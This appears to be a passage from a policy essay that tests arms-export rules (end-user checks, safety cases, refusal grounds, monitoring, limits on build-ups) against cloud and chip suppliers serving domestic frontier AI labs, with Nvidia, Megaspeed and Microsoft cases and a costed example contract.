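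It is sometimes hard to say who is supplying whom. Nvidia sells chips to some smaller cloud companies and promises to rent computing power back from them, though they can drop Nvidia whenever another customer offers more. In July these promises came to $36 billion, and Nvidia had agreed to spend a further $29 billion on cloud services, partly to develop its own AI models. Cen and colleagues' map of the industry includes Nvidia among 36 major model providers. They also note that when relationships form a loop, no company in it is clearly upstream of the others. A duty that falls on "the supplier" is hard to apply to a company that is also an investor, a customer and a competitor.

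### Labs that supply themselves

Google trains its models on chips it designed, in data centres it owns, so there is no sale it could refuse. Similarly, the Arms Trade Treaty doesn't count it as a transfer when an army takes its own tanks abroad.

TSMC could still refuse to make Google's chips. But it would have to decide at the time of the order, perhaps years before anyone knew which model the chips would train, and the same chips also run Google's cloud business. TSMC would have much less information than a cloud provider deciding whether to renew a lab's contract.

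If governments relied on suppliers to restrain the labs, the restraint would fall mainly on companies such as Anthropic that buy compute from others. Google would largely escape it, and other labs would have a reason to build their own data centres. A law that applied directly to the labs would treat them all alike. This is a better argument for regulators than the one about borders, because it doesn't depend on where the buyer is.

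### When a gap in the law returns the duty to the supplier

A merchant who rents scaffolding to builders can reasonably leave safety to an inspector who visits every building site each week. But if the town has no inspector, and the merchant knows that one builder's scaffolding has already collapsed twice, it is hard to justify continuing to rent to that builder without asking questions. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights similarly holds that arms companies keep their responsibilities even when a government neglects its own.

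If legislators had heard the evidence about a certain kind of training run and decided to allow it, a supplier would have some reason to defer to them. They might have been wrong, but they would have had the authority to decide and access to more evidence. If the law covers only foreign customers and finished products, nobody has made a decision about domestic training runs for the supplier to defer to. Most American law on training and internal testing in late 2026 was closer to the second case.

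The supplier's duty should be about as large as the gap that regulation leaves. Nvidia doesn't need its own policy on which foreigners may use Anthropic's models, since the Commerce Department has shown that it will make that decision. Nvidia has more reason to ask how a lab isolates its test machines. A supplier that lobbies against regulating the labs also can't fairly say that safety is the regulator's job.

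Many people will object that private companies shouldn't act as regulators, since nobody elected Nvidia's directors. A company that loses a licence can usually appeal to a court, whereas a lab that loses a chip order usually can't. Google rents compute to labs that compete with its own, so it might be too quick to judge them reckless. Suppliers that agreed among themselves to refuse a lab could also break antitrust law, which is a serious problem for the idea that several of them should refuse together.

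These are good reasons for suppliers not to write the safety rules for a whole industry. They count for less when one company declines to rent its own machines to a project because it has strong evidence that the project is reckless. Companies routinely turn down customers for worse reasons. The objection also assumes that an elected government would decide if the supplier didn't, but where the law has a gap, the decision falls to the lab's directors, who are also unelected.

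New law could change this balance fairly quickly. If the Commission investigates the break-ins and the courts agree that the AI Act covers tests inside a lab, suppliers could leave more of the matter to the Commission, at least for labs that want to sell in Europe. For suppliers to do the same in the United States, an agency would need the power to inspect a training run and stop it without first proving that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would have to use that power. European arms exporters have had strict rules for years, but most of their governments still seldom check what happened to the weapons.

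Better figures would help with the factual dispute. Cloud providers know roughly where their customers are and how much compute each one rents. If they published totals by the user's country, the figures would show how much frontier training existing border rules already cover. Most of it is probably done by American companies using chips in the United States, and if so, even a perfectly enforced export law would not cover it.

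## Which rules of the arms trade still apply to compute, tested one by one

Export law probably doesn't cover most frontier training, but a supplier could still follow an arms exporter's rules wherever the reasons for them apply. The table tests eight of these rules on a company that supplies computing power to a frontier lab in its own country. In the third column, "intent" means the lab intends no harm, "shared risk" means a catastrophe would endanger everyone, including the supplier, and "home buyer" means the lab is a private firm in the supplier's country.

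| Rule | Reason behind it | Difference that touches the reason | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Know the end user | A judgement about one buyer is useless if another gets the goods | Home buyer: everybody knows who the big labs are | Kept, but it settles little |
| Assess the end use | The seller can foresee some harms while it can still refuse | Intent: the lab's purpose is harmless, and the danger lies in how it works | Changed |
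| Refuse at a set level of risk | Nobody can prove an abuse before it happens | Intent: there is no record of abuses to predict from. Shared risk: the possible loss is larger | Changed |
| Require safeguards | Some risky sales are worth making if the buyer can reduce the risk | None | Kept |
| Check after delivery | A buyer may break its promises | Home buyer: a regulator could check instead, if it had the power | Kept, and much easier for rented compute |
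| Prevent diversion | Officials approve one buyer and one use | Home buyer: rented chips stay in the provider's building | Dropped |
| Take responsibility whatever the licence says | Governments have motives to approve bad sales | Home buyer: there is usually no licence at all | Kept |
| Avoid destabilising build-ups | A large stock alarms rivals and makes any disaster worse | Home buyer: one government has authority over all the rivals | Changed |

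Shared risk appears only once because none of these rules exists to protect the seller from its own sale.

### Famous customers

Banks have to find out who their customers are and report suspicious ones to the government. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for American compute providers, an idea Microsoft had already suggested. The duty would apply only to customers using about as much compute as it took to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Providers bill by the hour, so they could work out, without looking at a customer's data, how many calculations it had paid for.

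A customer approaching the threshold would have to prove that it was a registered company, name its directors and owners, and outline what it would use the compute for. The provider would look into any subletting, check the customer's answers against government registers, watch for changes in use, and report customers that matched a high-risk profile.

A famous lab would easily pass nearly all of these checks. Microsoft doesn't need a certificate of incorporation to know who OpenAI is. Most of the warning signs on Egan and Heim's list concern foreign connections or money from unclear sources. Another is a request for much more compute than the leading models normally need, which every ambitious lab would make, careful or not. The most useful check on a domestic lab, which gets one line, is for the provider to confirm that the customer follows safe-development practices. Egan and Heim included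 it only in case such practices became compulsory.

The identity check is still worth keeping, since it costs little and some large customers are not well known. A known lab might also lend part of its allocation to an unknown partner. Customers could try to stay under the threshold by splitting an order between providers, as some bank customers split up their cash transactions when American banks had to report those above $10,000.

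*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gave providers a larger role, as intermediaries between labs and regulators. Providers would help protect models from theft, record who used how much compute, verify what customers had declared, and cut off customers that broke the rules. Airlines already do something similar when they check passengers' identities and turn some away, but they don't decide who gets a passport. Providers would likewise mostly enforce rules that a government had made.

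Heim and colleagues wanted the checks to cover domestic customers as well as foreign ones. The US government only ever took up the checks on foreign customers, and the 2023 executive order behind that effort is no longer in effect. A compute threshold survives in the November 2026 rule on rented computing, which applies once a data centre provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Before that rule, the government had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

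"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how fast chips can calculate. An H200 has a little under 16,000 units, so about 750 of them reach the limit. An American lab that rented 100,000 H200s at home would have about 130 times that much, and no American law would require the provider to ask what they were for. The rule also requires licences for five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with American headquarters.

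### How safely the lab works

An arms exporter can often learn how dangerous a sale is by asking what the goods are for, but a compute supplier learns almost nothing from that question, because a frontier lab can truthfully answer that it wants to train a more capable general-purpose model. The danger depends on how safely the lab works, so the supplier has to ask about that, as reactor exporters ask about a country's safety regulator.

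A cloud provider can't find this out from its machines. Heim and colleagues explain that a provider that can't see a lab's code and data couldn't confirm whether the lab had run a particular safety test, or shut down one dangerous model without affecting the lab's other work. They hope that *confidential computing*, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, will eventually let a lab prove such things without revealing its secrets.

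For now, the supplier would have to ask for documents. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that before a frontier training run, a lab should submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. The argument would cover the abilities and dangers the lab expects and its plans for protecting and testing the model. Builders and operators of nuclear plants already have to make such a "safety case". Belfield means the document for regulators, who might eventually have to approve each run, but a supplier could ask for it too.

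Someone independent then has to judge whether the argument is sound. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify labs that meet a heightened standard of care. Labs would join voluntarily and in return get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A compute supplier could rely on the certificate as a mortgage lender relies on a surveyor's report.

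Ball would have several bodies compete to certify labs, so a lab might look for the most lenient one. The proposal includes safeguards against this, and a supplier could add its own by announcing which certificates it accepts. Ball would also assess the whole company instead of each model, because labs now update their models almost every week. This suits a supplier, whose contract is with the company and may last through several models. But a generally careful company can still start a reckless project, so a supplier would also want a safety case for the largest training runs.

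### Refusals and safeguards

The EU's clear-risk test relies heavily on the buyer's record. No frontier lab has a record of causing catastrophes, but any of them might cause one. Compute suppliers would therefore have to refuse every lab if a possible catastrophe were enough, and none if they required a past one.

The Arms Trade Treaty's overriding-risk test is easier to adapt, because officials apply it only after considering safeguards, and Control Arms wants them to weigh how serious the harm could be. The possible loss from a frontier model is so large that a supplier shouldn't wait for the kind of proof a court would need. But the supplier can't sensibly set its limit as a probability either, because nobody can estimate the probability of such a loss to within a factor of a thousand.

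The supplier could instead decide in advance which facts would make it refuse an order. It might refuse a lab that won't let any outsider examine its safety tests, has hidden a serious accident, or knows about a serious fault that it could cheaply fix and hasn't. These facts are about a particular lab's conduct, so unlike the general worry that AI might be dangerous, they distinguish one lab from another. The supplier should write the list before the order arrives, because a company that decides what to tolerate while looking at a billion-dollar contract will probably tolerate too much.

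Any list of grounds for refusal will become out of date. Ball points out that several thresholds for regulating AI models failed to cover the first reasoning models, which were plainly among the most capable of their time, because the drafters had assumed that labs would keep building models the same way. A supplier would need to revise its list at least every year and tell its customers when it did.

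**Safeguards.** None of the three differences affects the reason for requiring safeguards, and in one respect safeguards should work better with labs than with armies. A regime may promise to train its police in human rights without meaning it, but a lab generally wants its precautions to succeed. The lab may still be tempted to skip precautions that slow it down, so the supplier should concentrate on those. After the break-ins of 2026, one obvious condition is that someone other than the testing contractor must confirm that a test machine is offline. The supplier could also require the lab to report serious incidents within a few days and to name the person who can halt a training run.

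A cloud provider must supply some of the safeguards itself. Heim and colleagues explain that providers normally guard the building, the hardware and the network, while customers control their own software and decide which employees have access. A thief can get in if either the provider or the customer is careless. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. A company at that level could probably keep out organised criminals and disloyal employees, but not a capable government.

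### What a seller can check afterwards

Once Nvidia has sold a chip, it needs the owner's cooperation to inspect it, and even a visit may reveal little. In December 2026 Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that Nvidia had sent people to the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, after claims that chips were being diverted, and that they had found no evidence of it. When senators pressed him, he added that some chips were still in boxes awaiting installation, and that Nvidia had got the impression Megaspeed didn't want it to look inside all of them. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a list of customers that Nvidia won't supply, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026).

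US authorities say that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed broke export controls, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes records Bloomberg found of Megaspeed's imports after Nvidia stopped selling to it. If the figures are right, Megaspeed presumably bought the chips from somebody else, so even the only maker of a product can't be sure of keeping it from a customer.

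Huang still maintained that Nvidia's immediate partners were not diverting chips, but he told the committee "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which it hopes will help detect smuggling. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, adds that Nvidia was setting up a team for national security and global intelligence. Software that reports every day should be harder to fool than an occasional visitor. But the software is mostly for finding missing chips, and a domestic lab's chips aren't missing.

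Rented compute is different because the provider still runs the machines and, as Egan and Heim point out, can cut a customer off at any time. If a customer said it was only running finished models but seemed to be training a new one, the provider could ask why and slow or suspend the work until it got an answer. Arms inspectors have no comparable power and can at best confirm that a rifle is still in the depot.

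### Microsoft and the Israeli military's cloud storage

The most instructive case of a provider using this power began in August 2025. The Guardian and the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Sources in the unit said intelligence from the calls had helped identify bombing targets in Gaza. Three months earlier, Microsoft had said it had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people there.

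Microsoft opened a review. Its president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the company had not looked at the customer's content, because it had promised its customers privacy. The reviewers instead used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. These supported parts of the Guardian's report, including how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands and its use of Microsoft's AI services. Because Microsoft had not listened to the recorded calls, it could not confirm from them who was speaking or what the unit did with the recordings.

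The company then disabled specific storage and AI services for one unit in the ministry. It relied on its standard terms, which bar customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity, continued. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that sources expected the unit to transfer them to Amazon's cloud.

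A provider can evidently act without reading a customer's files, and cut off part of the customer's work without ending the whole relationship. It may need outsiders to tell it where to look, since Microsoft's first review missed what journalists found by talking to people inside the unit. Shutting off compute also has a limit, since Microsoft could stop providing storage but couldn't make the unit give up the recordings. Similarly, a lab cut off halfway through a training run could take its partly trained model to another provider and continue.

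Still, the Microsoft case was much closer to an arms sale than to a training run. The customer was part of a foreign army, and it deliberately recorded the calls of people living under that army's power. Microsoft already had a rule against mass surveillance, so it mainly had to decide whether the customer had broken it. A provider with doubts about a lab would have to judge whether a precaution was good enough, which it couldn't learn from storage bills or internal emails.

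### Chips that stay where they are

When a provider rents chips to a domestic lab, the chips never leave the provider's data centre, so a separate rule against diverting them would do nothing. Diversion can also mean the same buyer switching to a different use, but a provider that watches for such changes after delivery already covers this.

The model is the asset most likely to leave a domestic lab. If a foreign government copied a lab's most capable model, it would have the result of hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of compute without renting any. The supplier should therefore include security among the safeguards and demand it before training begins. Buyers abroad can physically move the chips, so exporters still need the original rule, and Megaspeed is a fair illustration of why. A domestic lab that owned its chips could also sell its old ones overseas, but export law would then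 apply to the lab.

### Working without a licence

According to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), Huang's defence over Megaspeed was that Nvidia hadn't known. A Republican senator responded by demanding letters from the Commerce Department that would show what officials had told the company. That is a sensible way to find out whether a company obeyed the law, but the UN's principles for business expect more, because they require a company to investigate for itself.

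The rule that an arms company must make its own judgement applies at least as strongly to a compute provider that supplies a domestic lab, because the provider will usually have no licence to cite and no letter to act on.

Suppliers seem unlikely to keep this rule without penalties. Egan and Heim report that from 1972 to 1985, regulators didn't enforce a requirement that American banks report large cash transactions, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty. Cloud providers may well ignore a moral duty, since banks mostly ignored a clear legal one for 13 years.

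Banking also shows how expensive customer checks can become. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. But banks must check many millions of customers, whereas Egan and Heim expected their compute threshold to affect only a few customers of a few large providers.

### Build-ups without a hostile buyer

Arms-control officials worry about the size of a stockpile as well as the character of its owner, because a buildup can be dangerous even between countries that want only to defend themselves. If one country buys missiles, its neighbour can't be sure what they are for, so it buys some too. The first country then feels less safe than before and orders more, and both end up with enough missiles to turn a misunderstanding at the border into a catastrophe. Preventing "destabilising accumulations" is a stated aim of the Wassenaar Arrangement,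 through which about 40 countries coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use exports.

The same thing could happen between frontier labs. If one lab reserves 100,000 chips, its competitors have a reason to reserve more and to spend less time on testing, even if they would all prefer to go slowly. A large concentration of compute may also be dangerous because it lets a lab build a more capable model, which can do more damage if something goes wrong. Neither danger depends on the lab meaning harm, so a rule about build-ups avoids the objection that defeats the clear-risk test.

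Arms control can also restrict goods because of what they can do. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary agreement that seven governments made in 1987 and 35 now follow. Its strictest category includes complete rockets and drones able to carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members have a strong presumption against exporting these, whatever the buyer's purpose, and the rare exceptions require binding assurances from the buyer's government. A country that only wants to launch weather satellites gets no automatic permission, because the same rocket could carry a nuclear warhead and a later government might want to use it that way.

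This rule comes closer than any other arms rule to what critics of frontier AI want. A cluster that can train a model to design medicines can probably train one to find software flaws, and the lab may not know in advance how good the model will be at either. On the missile regime's reasoning, a supplier should treat very large orders as dangerous until somebody shows otherwise, even if it doesn't suspect the customer of anything.

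The missile regime's limits correspond roughly to the weight of a simple nuclear warhead and the distance it would have to travel, but nobody has found a number of chips that separates safe models from dangerous ones. Egan and Heim note that better algorithms make the same compute go further, which is a reason to lower a threshold over time, while better defences against misuse would be a reason to raise it. The missile regime has had trouble with its numbers too. In 2020 the United States decided to apply the weaker presumption for less sensitive goods to drones flying slower than 800 kilometres an hour, because it thought the old limits were obstructing sales of aircraft that nobody had in mind in 1987. The regime also covers only exports and leaves its members free to build whatever missiles they like at home, so using it as a model for domestic labs means extending it to a case it excludes.

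It is also hard for one supplier to limit a lab's build-up of chips. If three providers each rent 50,000 chips to the same lab, none of them can see from its own records that the lab has 150,000. They could share their figures, but antitrust law may forbid that. A government could add up the figures without this problem. Belfield proposes that governments let companies accumulate the largest concentrations of advanced chips only if they comply with safety rules. This would also cover a lab that owns its data centres, which no supplier can limit by refusing service.

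The rule still applies, but mainly as a job for governments. Until a government takes it on, a supplier can apply the missile regime's presumption of denial to its own largest orders. Above a certain size, a lab would get the chips only after making a convincing safety case, while a smaller customer would get them unless there was evidence against it. The drawback is that this favours the biggest labs, which can afford to write long safety cases, over a new competitor with a better idea but no compliance department.

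### One contract, rule by rule

Suppose an American lab asks to rent 100,000 chips from an American cloud firm for 180 days to train its next model. At $2 per chip per hour, the contract is worth $4.8 million a day, or $864 million in total. These figures are invented, but the proportions are probably more realistic than the amounts.

The firm first checks who the customer is. The check takes a week and costs about $20,000, mostly because the lab turns out to be lending a tenth of the chips to a small partner company. The partner's owners are respectable, and the firm adds a clause forbidding the lab to lend chips to anyone else.

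Next, an outside reviewer spends six weeks on the lab's safety case and charges $3 million. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for those six weeks would cost about another $200 million, so the firm starts the review while the data centre is still under construction. If the firm were in a hurry, it would be under great pressure to skip the review.

The firm compares the findings with its published grounds for refusal. The lab has hidden nothing and has let the reviewer see its tests, so the firm has no reason to refuse. The rule has cost the firm no money this time, although at least one other lab may have read those grounds and gone to a less demanding provider.

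The reviewer found that nobody had checked whether the lab's security-testing machines were offline, so the firm requires an independent check, which costs $200,000. It also requires the lab to pause training twice, for three days each time, to test the unfinished model for dangerous abilities. Leaving the chips idle during these pauses costs $28.8 million. This is by far the most expensive condition, and the lab will argue, perhaps correctly, that one pause would be enough.

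During the contract, two engineers compare the lab's use of the chips with its plan and follow up on anything unexpected, at a cost of $1 million. The lab also has to reveal its schedule to a company that may sell its own AI models, so the engineers must not talk to the part of that company that competes with the lab.

To take responsibility for its decision, the firm's board signs a record of what it knew and why it went ahead. The record takes little effort to write, but if there is an accident, it will be the first document the victims' lawyers ask for, so the firm's own lawyers will probably advise against writing it.

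Finally, the firm asks how much compute the lab has elsewhere. The lab says 60,000 chips, which the firm can't verify. The firm adds these to its own 100,000 when deciding how strong the safety case needs to be, and tells the lab to report any large increase. The burden falls mainly on the lab, which has to disclose a commercial secret.

Altogether, the checks and safeguards cost about $33 million, or just under 4 percent of the contract. The firm may have to split this cost with the lab to keep the order.

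**Wrongly refusing.** Suppose the reviewer had misread the evidence and the firm had turned away a careful lab. In a shortage, the firm might find another customer within two weeks and lose about $67 million. The lab might lose four months. If its model would have helped develop a medicine that saves 10,000 people a year, and nobody else would have developed it sooner, more than 3,000 people would die because of the delay. A less careful competitor might also get further ahead. The expected loss was 8,000 lives in the earlier example of a sale that added a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody, so wrongly refusing can do harm on a similar scale to wrongly supplying.

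Such mistakes could be common even with good reviewers. If one lab in ten is reckless, and a review catches nine out of ten reckless labs but also fails one careful lab in ten, then out of 100 labs it would fail nine reckless ones and nine careful ones, so half of the refusals would be mistakes.

A bad review should therefore usually lead to a second review by different people before a refusal. The cloud firm has time for this because it can start with a tenth of the chips, or suspend the work for a few days, at a cost of $4.8 million a day, if something looks wrong later. A company selling the same 100,000 chips outright would have to decide on the day of the sale whether it would rather risk wrongly supplying the buyer or wrongly refusing it.
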